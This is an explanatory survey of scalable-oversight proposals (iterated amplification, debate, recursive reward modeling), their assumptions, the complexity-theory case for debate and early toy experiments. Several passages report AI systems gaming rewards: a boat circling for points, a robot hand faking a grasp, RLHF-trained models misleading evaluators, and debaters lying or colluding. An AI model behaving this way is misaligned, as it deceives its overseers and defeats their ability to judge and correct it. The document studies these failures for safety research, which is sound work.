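# How theoretical AI alignment proposals change when they become experiments

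## The problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the overseer cannot evaluate unaided. The overseer is the person or model whose judgments the system learns from. Ordinary training assumes that a person or program can tell good work from bad, and this becomes less plausible as AI systems take on work that their overseers only partly understand. In 2018, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for addressing the problem: iterated amplification (a model learns to imitate a person who has copies of that model as helpers), debate (two AIs argue before a judge, and training rewards the winner) and recursive reward modeling (AI assistants help people judge the next AI). Nobody could test any of them as written. Eight years of experiments have followed, but *Comprehension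 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is still no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

### Where a training signal comes from

A machine learning system learns from a training signal, which can be labels, a score, or any other measure of its performance. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from.

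Some tasks can be checked automatically. A program can count the score in the board game Go or confirm that a list of numbers is in order. Such checks take almost no compute and return the same score every time. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) also argues in their favor that, because the reward is a known computation, it is possible to reason about what a model is learning to do.

Self-play shows how capable a system can become when its results can be checked automatically. A program trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, even as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way over 40 days. David Silver, one of its developers, recalls in an interview reprinted by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, that the program rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then discarded some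 of them for openings nobody knew. No person had to judge its moves, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training debaters by self-play too, but with a human judge deciding who wins, so their method depends heavily on the judge.

Most useful tasks can't be checked automatically, so people provide the training signal. They can demonstrate the task, for example by labeling images or steering a robot by remote control, and the system learns to imitate them. Or they can judge the system's attempts, which works for more tasks than demonstration does. Anyone can see whether a simulated robot did a backflip, though hardly anyone could steer it through one.

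Christiano and colleagues describe some tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, as "beyond human scale". One person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge it. It may be possible to build the transit system and see how the city fares, but they estimate that each new data point would take ten years, which is too slow to provide a useful training signal.

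### Reward models and learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward behavior that earns more of it. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used a reward model, a second system that learns to predict the person's judgments and then scores the behavior in the person's place.

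OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains the procedure with the example of a simulated robot learning to do a backflip. The robot began with random movements. From time to time, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm fitted a reward model to those choices, trained the robot to maximize the model's score, and showed the person more pairs of clips where the model was least certain. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour to make, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

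This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became a standard way to train language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The person influences only the "what", and only through the reward model. If the person consistently overrates some kind of behavior, the reward model learns the same mistake, and training then rewards the system for producing more of that behavior.

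Developers now combine several signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, automatic checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics, where a language model scores an answer against written criteria. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model's preferences replace human ones. Using a model to score answers saves people a lot of time, but someone still has to know whether the scores are right.

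### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in how the reward is determined. Leike and colleagues divide it into reward gaming, where the system exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by altering the code.

The best-known case of gaming comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent to play it and rewarded the agent for its score, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues treat cases like this as instances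 of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Putting a person in charge of the reward does not always prevent failures like the boat's, even though anyone watching the boat could see that something had gone wrong. In another of the 2017 experiments on human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its progress from video. The hand learned to move in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate.

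The fix was easy because the researchers knew what grasping was and could tell that the hand was not doing it. For a task beyond human scale, nobody has a comparable way to check whether the system is doing what was intended.

### When a convincing answer and a good one look the same

A driver takes a car to a garage because of a strange noise. The mechanic replaces a part and explains why at some length. The driver can hear that the noise has stopped but cannot tell whether the part needed replacing or whether a much cheaper repair would have worked. If the garage pays its mechanics according to customer ratings, a wrong diagnosis earns five stars as long as it is explained as clearly as a correct one. Over time the garage will end up with mechanics who are good at explaining. Collecting more ratings does not help, because other drivers cannot judge the repairs either.

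*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the main comparison, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate adviser 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the accurate one 38 percent.

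The researchers chose questions that people find hard (undergraduates in a trial run got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing), so these figures apply only to advice that the listener has little to check against. An overseer in scalable oversight is in the same position as that listener.

Training can make supervision harder because it selects for whatever wins approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after training on human feedback, using question-answering and programming tasks. Approval went up without a matching gain in correctness, and evaluators accepted more wrong answers, often with high confidence. When the researchers trained models with a better reward, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning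 itself.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the point. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Optimizing for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.

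Science has progressed despite fallible reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues credit repeated testing against the world. But they worry that a mistaken safety judgment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody had a chance to find the mistake. How reassuring the history of science is depends on how often testing reveals mistakes in time, and how much harm they do first.

### Why experiments need substitutes

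The obvious way to test a method for supervising superhuman AI is to use it on a superhuman AI, but this was not possible in 2018. Irving and colleagues observed that existing systems were mostly weaker than humans, and that dialog systems were far too weak for debates in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that its experiments started small because tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype, and because using a real person as the source of the training signal added complications. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) still named the lack of systems that broadly exceed human abilities as the main difficulty for experiments.

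Better AI eases that difficulty, but researchers still have to find out whether a supervision method works. Jan Leike, first author of the recursive reward modeling paper, argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that researchers who build prototypes must be able to know whether they are making progress. That requires answers someone can check, and a task with checkable answers is not really beyond human supervision. Experimenters get around this by choosing tasks with known answers and withholding the answers from the overseer. OpenAI's account of amplification describes tasks with direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

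Every experiment substitutes something for the real situation, and what it can show depends on what the researchers choose as the substitute.

- **What stood in for the overseer?** It might be a short program, a person who has not read the relevant text, or a small language model. A program has no prejudices and never gets tired, so success with one reveals little about people.
- **What stood in for the stronger AI?** It might be a person who has seen something the judge has not, or a larger model than the judge.
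- **Did the researchers train anything?** Many experiments only run a protocol with existing models. The boat and the robot hand found their loopholes in the course of training, and an experiment without training gives a system no chance to adapt to the weaknesses of its judge.
- **How did the researchers know the right answer?** It also matters where that knowledge went. Irving and colleagues warned against training the judge together with the debaters, because this would assume knowledge of the truth during the debate, which is exactly what debate is meant to do without.

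A recent experiment at Google DeepMind clearly answers all four questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the overseer. The stronger AI was a more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which they trained by reinforcement learning while keeping the overseer fixed. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with reference answers. In the debate runs, they used those answers only to measure the results, not to calculate the reward.

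### Assumptions kept, dropped and redefined

Those answers let us check what happened to each assumption of the original proposal. Researchers keep an assumption when the experiment relies on it in its original sense. They drop it openly when they leave it out and say so. They redefine it when they replace it with a different condition that plays the same role in the argument.

In the first amplification experiment, Christiano and colleagues kept the proposal's requirement that the model learn without labeled answers to the full questions. They replaced the human who splits up questions with a hand-written algorithm, and stated that the experiments therefore provided no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

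An experiment can sometimes drop an assumption without losing much, though researchers may disagree about how much is lost. In one of the two "relaxations" that Bowman and colleagues list for the design they adopted, participants only talk to the model and never retrain it. They argue that success under this condition is nearly as good as success without it, since the answers a human and a model reach together could later serve as training data. This argument is reasonable, but a model that isn't being trained on the participants' approval is under no training pressure to produce answers they would wrongly approve, so the experiment may leave out the hardest part of the problem.

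The clearest redefinition is in the debate paper. The proposal concerns AIs that think better than their judge. Lacking such AIs, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, and openly described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". A reader could still mistake a result about one condition for a result about the other. A judge who has not seen a document can often settle a dispute by reading the one sentence that matters, but showing a sentence to a judge who has the whole document and cannot follow its reasoning may achieve nothing.

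Bowman and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) together cite most of the work in this outline.

| Year | Work |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The three proposals; toy experiments on debate and amplification |
| 2019 | A call to test debate with people in the AIs' roles |
| 2021 | Book summaries built up from summaries of parts; a proposal to test oversight with non-experts |
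| 2022 | Model-written critiques to help human evaluators; short debates between people on reading questions; the non-expert experiment of Bowman and colleagues |
| 2023 | Further debates between people, and debates between language models; early training of debaters; small models as supervisors of larger ones |
| 2024 | Larger debate tests with human and model judges; new proofs about debate |
| 2025 | Further theory of debate; studies of how oversight changes as the capability gap grows |
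| 2026 | Reinforcement learning of debaters on mathematics; further theory of debate |

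## The three proposals as written and what each assumed

All three proposals start with a person who can judge easy work but not hard work, and use AI to extend what that person can judge. The 2018 papers state most of their assumptions openly, but in scattered places and with different terms for similar ideas.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the AI system X. In ordinary training, H would demonstrate the task or grade X's attempts. In amplification, H and several copies of the current X work together on the same problem. Christiano and colleagues write this team as Amplify^H(X), and X learns from what the team produces.

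The version in the paper answers questions. Given a hard question, H asks a copy of X a smaller question whose answer would help. H reads the answer, asks another small question, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original. X then learns to predict H's final answer from the original question alone. Christiano calls this second step distillation, since it trains one fast model to reproduce the work of a slow team, made up of H and the copies of X. H then gets copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

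At first X gives random answers, so the team is only as good as H alone. But H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. Once the assistants can handle easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into easy pieces, and X learns those answers too. If this works, the team stays slightly better than X throughout training, so X can keep learning from it.

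The team can grow quickly. Suppose that H always asks three subquestions and that X copies the team perfectly each time. After one round, X is as good as one person. In the second round, H has three such assistants, so X learns to match a team of four. In the third, each of H's three assistants matches a team of four, so X learns to match a team of 13. After ten rounds, X matches a team of 29,524. In the limit, Christiano and colleagues aim for a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

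Training discards the subquestions, so the trained X does not contain this team and may reach the same answers by a completely different route. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. The drawback is that only the training, and nothing in X's structure, keeps it close to the team's reasoning.

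Paying a person to coordinate every team would be too expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then takes H's place in the teams that generate X's training data. H′ needs fewer examples than X because it never has to solve a whole problem. But it has to keep learning, because the answers it receives change as X improves.

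The goal still comes only from H's decisions. To choose between two transit systems, H might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Deciding how much disruption to accept in exchange for shorter journeys takes a value judgment, and X is supposed to learn such judgments from how H weighs the answers. Programs like AlphaGo Zero also learn by imitating a slower, stronger version of themselves, but the rules of Go determine who won. Amplification has no such external standard and relies on the assumption that every judgment in the scheme traces back to decisions made by people.

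It also depends on decomposability, the assumption that hard tasks split into parts an overseer can handle. Christiano and colleagues claim that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together are only 10 percent better than one, X still has something to learn. The copies can work one after another, so it does not matter if a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no conflicting interests for H to manage. As support, Christiano and colleagues note that human organizations often outperform individuals despite such conflicts.

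The team may only need to be slightly better than X, but it has to be better in every round. If H runs out of useful ways to split a problem, the team is no better than X and the improvement stops, however well the earlier rounds went. A company's success is only partial evidence that this can work, because its employees usually know a good deal about the whole project. X also needs practice on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, not only on the questions that people care about, so someone has to choose the training questions carefully.

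### Debate

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game with five rules:

1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge might be instructed to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Both debaters can be copies of one model that trains against itself. After training, nobody needs to run the debate, because the second step already gives the user the answer they wanted.

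In the example debate, Alice and Bob argue over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better to the judge because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

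"AI Safety via Debate" proposes that debates follow a single line of argument, because the full tree of arguments and counterarguments is far too large for a person to read. In the paper's vacation example, the debaters don't list the advantages of each place. If Alice proposes Alaska, her opponent replies with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. Each debater picks the branch that is worst for its opponent, so if both are strong, the path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, a novice watching two masters play Go can count the score and learn who is probably better without understanding the moves.

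The proposal depends on the truth advantage, the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope for three further things, which they state in terms of Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

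- In every equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
- Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in many small steps, can find strategies close to an equilibrium, and training stays stable once it gets there.
- Debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

The second hope is that training can reach an equilibrium, which a truth advantage does not guarantee. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both debaters become honest, so they stop practicing catching lies and forget how to do it. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Playing against older versions of the model sometimes prevents this, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play. Real systems would only get close to an equilibrium, and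 it is a separate question whether debaters that play almost optimally are also almost honest.

The third hope is competitiveness, the assumption that the safe method yields systems about as capable as unrestricted training does. Debaters may need extra capacity to argue well as well as know the answer. In their announcement of the method, Irving and colleagues added that training debaters takes more computation than training a model to answer directly. They also gave two reasons for optimism. A strong model might look for objections to its own view without being told to, because doing so is a good way to think, and people may not want to rely on answers that nobody can explain.

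Irving and colleagues also stress that no debater is forced to lie. Unlike a lawyer, who has to argue for the client, a debater chooses its own answer and may agree with its opponent, so training gives no debater the job of fooling the judge. They still admit that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because, without a definition of honesty, the two could collude on consistent lies. In their own experiments, they dropped the free choice and made one side lie, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, a debater with a choice would learn to be honest.

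The capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI and its overseer, is much wider in debate than in amplification. An amplified team is supposed to stay slightly ahead of the model it trains, while a debate judge may be far behind both debaters. Debate depends instead on the debaters having similar ability, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same model for both sides keeps them evenly matched.

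The judge also has to be good enough to settle the point on which the debaters finally disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can check. Because Alice has named the first mistake, she cannot later claim an earlier one. Debate therefore also needs a form of decomposability, with the debaters breaking the problem into parts.

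Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking inferences full of words they don't understand, and they tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Some judgments also depend on weighing many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate about one piece may distort those judgments. The judge should therefore reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully defends that admission. Irving and colleagues would accept honest ignorance from the system, but thought that successful lies could be disastrous.

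### What a limited judge can decide in theory

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems take to solve and groups yes-or-no problems into classes.

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. For example, it may be hard to find a route through a road network that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start, but anyone with a map can check a proposed route. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe each class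 is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which problems it can decide with different kinds of help. On its own, it can decide problems in P. If one AI can show it a proof x, it can decide problems in NP, since the answer is "yes" exactly when some x exists that the judge would accept. In a debate of two turns, Alice offers x and Bob offers an objection y. Alice can be sure of winning if there is an x that the judge accepts whatever y Bob chooses. In symbols, with H for the judge and q for the question, the condition is:

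∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another symbol, alternating between the two. By a standard result in complexity theory, every problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this kind, with polynomially many turns and a final check that takes polynomial time. This proves the theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

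Counting prime numbers shows what the debaters do. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice lies and says there are seven. The judge asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to seven, or the judge would notice, so at least one of them must be false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in turn.

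| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks this one number, finds that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have challenged the count that included it. If Alice had said six and given true counts at every step, Bob would have found no false count to challenge.

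The debate saves little work for 16 numbers. For the numbers up to 2^100, about 10^30 of them, it takes only 100 halvings, and the judge still does some addition and tests a single number. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues knew of would need roughly 10^15 steps.

The judge can do so little because the debaters do the hard computation. Alice must know the true counts to be honest, and Bob must know which of her counts is false. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake within its limits. Irving and colleagues describe the results as "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the results that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what an AI can learn. The theorem also lets us choose a judge to suit each problem, which isn't possible in real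 debates because nobody can choose how human judgment works.

The example also works because a false total must contain a false part. Irving and colleagues show that this can fail when chance is involved. If Alice simulates a process with some randomness at every step, she can pick outcomes that are each plausible but wildly improbable together, and Bob can't point to any single step as false.

Later theory has reduced the judge's work even further. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. For a calculation with 2^20 logic gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that,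 for every problem efficient debates can decide, the number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), by other theorists, models human judgment as a black box that the debaters and the judge can query, and seeks protocols that need few queries. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, although Brown-Cohen and Irving had already helped prove results for debaters with limited computing power.

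None of this shows that training would find the winning strategies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* and model debaters who have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. The researchers construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn to answer but that cooperating debaters learn to answer after a fixed number of mistakes.

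A judge's errors can do more damage in debate than in ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct answer after each guess and its error rate eventually falls to about the rate of false feedback. With debate, there are problems where each wrong verdict can cause several mistakes. Ignoring constant factors, a judge who is wrong 1 percent of the time could leave the learner wrong 10 percent of the time, or worse. These problems are specially constructed, and the effect may be smaller on natural questions, but they show that training can be unable to find an honest winning strategy even when one exists.

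Lechner and colleagues doubt that the theorem describes the right capability gap. They argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, because it will run on a physical computer like any other program. Its advantage over people probably comes from what it has learned about the world. If they are right, a judge with less computing power than the debaters is a poor model of a person who has not learned what the AI has.

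### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues start from ordinary reward modeling. They assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior, as with the simulated robot's backflip.

They acknowledge that the second assumption can fail. If the output is only a "yes" or a "no", checking it may be as hard as working out the answer. They suggest also asking for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That helps only if the user can tell a correct explanation from one that is merely persuasive, which the driver at the garage could not do.

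Recursion is used when the user can't evaluate an outcome alone because it is too technical, too complex or too slow to appear. The user first trains an agent, A1, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. A1 then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A2, which learns a harder task. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k), for example by summarizing large amounts of data, looking up relevant facts, or solving smaller problems that the user hands over.

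The main example of recursive reward modeling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read every draft in full. Assistants could instead summarize the plot, check the spelling, follow how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, and each is simpler than writing the novel. The assistants are also trained through reward modeling. Each therefore learns a different, narrower task rather than a smaller version of the author's job, and the method needs the tasks to keep getting simpler until the user can judge them alone.

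Recursive reward modeling also requires decomposition, but only of the evaluation. The user doesn't need to know how to divide up the writing of a novel, but the division of the evaluation has to be exhaustive. If the assistants check plot, spelling and prose but nobody checks for plagiarism, the author agent may learn to earn a high reward by copying a good book. An omission like this can steer training in the wrong direction, whereas in amplification a clumsy division of the task can still be useful as long as it helps a little. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could look for what is missing.

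Whether mistakes accumulate is an open question. If A1 overlooks a certain kind of flaw, A2 may learn that the flaw is acceptable and then help the user judge A3. Leike and colleagues hope that training could dampen small errors, for example by using several agents at once or training some of them to look for mistakes. If the errors stay bounded, the argument for safety works like a proof by induction, in which the first agent is aligned with the user and each aligned agent helps produce another.

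The evaluation still starts with a human, but at each step the user does less of it and relies more on automated systems they have decided to trust. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company whose managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams, while the user instructs the chief executive and also teaches people throughout the hierarchy.

Even with a correct reward, an agent might fail to learn the right behavior because it explores too little or its training stalls. Leike and colleagues also require the method to be "economical", their version of competitiveness. If aligned agents cost more or perform worse than unaligned ones, developers will have a reason to build those instead.

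### One proposal or three?

When DeepMind's paper came out in November 2018, Vika (2018) announced it on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked there whether recursive reward modeling was just a case of Christiano's amplification. If so, he was glad of the extra resources but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no independent approach, which matters because approaches that share an assumption can all fail together.

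Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". His team had thought of amplification more narrowly, as a model imitating an expert's reasoning step by step. He wrote that on the broader reading, debate and even AlphaGo seemed to qualify, and it wasn't obvious to him what didn't. Christiano then defined iterated amplification as any procedure that alternates between giving an agent help that makes it more capable and training a faster agent to match the result. He said recursive reward modeling fitted this definition, although DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively, and no one in the thread answered that point.

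The reward modeling paper describes its method as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of supervised learning or imitation. This substitution makes a practical difference. To illustrate the imitation of expert reasoning, Leike and colleagues use the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The model would learn to reason as an expert might, by considering how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year and how long shops store the fruit. Under recursive reward modeling, the model could produce its estimate by any method, and the user would need help only to assess the result.

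Christiano's reply also explained why amplification might be safe. An aligned agent has to stay aligned when it is made more capable, and training has to produce an aligned successor, which requires an overseer smart enough to supervise the agent that is learning. He expected at least one of these two steps to contain almost all of the difficulty. He added that the human is not really essential, because the process might start from a simple core of reasoning that accepts correction. Starting from a human is therefore part of the method in the 2018 paper, but not part of Christiano's broader definition.

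Wei Dai asked separately about the person at the root. People make reasonable judgments in familiar circumstances, but a powerful AI could put a person in very unfamiliar ones. Leike agreed this was important but said it was outside the paper's scope.

Christiano and Irving thought debate was so close to amplification that either both would work or neither would, although debate does not fit Christiano's definition. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. They note that PSPACE can be described equivalently in terms of games with polynomially many moves, which correspond to debate, or recursion to polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. The two proposals also make similar assumptions about people. Debate requires lying to be harder than arguing against a lie, and amplification requires it to be harder than exposing a lie by asking questions.

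Amplification and debate differ in who finds the decisive question. In amplification, a person or a model that imitates a person has to think of it, while in debate an opponent with superhuman abilities can look for it. If the judge can compare only two vacation spots at a time, a debate needs two turns to find the best of 1,000, because one debater names a spot and the other names a better one if it exists. Amplification would need about ten rounds of pairwise comparisons. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the questioner as an opponent. Christiano and colleagues also note that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answers come from a debater with a position to defend.

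A later proof ranks the proposals differently. According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, amplification and recursive reward modeling can both solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. (HCH is a name for amplification's idealized limit, a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on.) In the proof, each copy computes one step of a long calculation by asking other copies about the previous step. This makes the chain of questions exponentially long, whereas Irving and colleagues allowed only polynomial depth. Training would have to pass correct answers along that whole chain, so the larger class is little evidence of which method would work better in practice.

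*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares all three methods and divides competitiveness into two conditions, and a method could easily meet one but not the other. Training competitiveness is whether the method is practical for developers to use, and performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system is capable enough that they would want to use it.

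### Where the assumptions differ

All three proposals need human judgment at their base, and all three need to produce AI that performs competitively with other AI systems. They differ most in who has to break the problem into parts, how much more capable the AI can be than its overseer, and whether anyone argues for a side.

| Assumption | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
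|---|---|---|---|
| Human root | A person, or a model that imitates one, splits questions and combines answers | A person, or a model that predicts one, judges the debates | A person gives feedback on every agent, with growing help from earlier agents |
| Decomposability | A person can split the task so that several copies do better than one | Debaters can narrow a dispute to a point that the judge can settle | The user can split the evaluation into easier parts without leaving anything out |
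| Truth advantage | It is harder to lie than to expose a lie by asking questions | It is harder to lie than to refute a lie | Not stated as such; the nearest premise is that evaluating is easier than doing |
| Learnable equilibrium | No game in the basic version, but the model must learn from a team that keeps changing | Training finds honest strategies and stays near them | No game in the basic version, but agents must learn what the reward favors and errors must not build up |
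| Capability gap | The model ends far above a lone person, but the team stays slightly ahead of it | Debaters may be far above the judge but must match each other | Each new agent may be beyond the unaided user, but not beyond the user with assistants |
| Free choice of side | Does not arise, since nobody argues for a side | Required: debaters choose their answers and may agree | Does not arise in the basic version, though an assistant may have the fixed role of critic |
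| Competitiveness | Learning from the team must not cost much more than other training | Debaters are about as strong as unrestricted AI | Aligned agents must not cost more or perform worse than others |

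## Toy experiments with a program in the overseer's place

OpenAI tested amplification and debate in 2018 with programs instead of people as overseers. A hand-written program split up the questions in the amplification experiment, and an image classifier judged the debates. This kept the experiments cheap and let the researchers check every answer, but it left most of the proposals' assumptions about people untested.

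### Five puzzles for amplification

Christiano and colleagues picked five puzzles from computer science. In each, the model X received a large set of facts, such as the links in a network, and had to answer questions about them. The program that replaced H, the human expert, never had access to all the facts at once. It could ask X a smaller question or look up a single fact, and the result of a look-up was always correct.

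| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by earlier variables? | Find the values of the two variables it depends on, then look up the result for that pair | 6,000 |
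| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Several separate networks each contain one labeled point. Which label belongs to the network containing x? | Find a point on the way from x to the label, then ask the same question from there | 20,000 |
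| Shortest path | How many links separate x from y? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Permutation powering is the easiest to work through. A permutation, written σ, is a fixed rearrangement, like one particular way of shuffling a deck of cards. It moves the card in position x to position σ(x), and σ^k(x) is where that card ends up after k repeats. The program uses two rules, one for even numbers of repeats and one for odd:

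σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose a shuffle of eight cards moves position 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The program has to find where the card in position 1 will be after five shuffles. It queries X for the card's position after two shuffles, and X returns 2. It then queries X for where a card in position 2 will be after two more, and X returns 5. Finally, it looks up where a single shuffle sends position 5 and returns the answer, 3.

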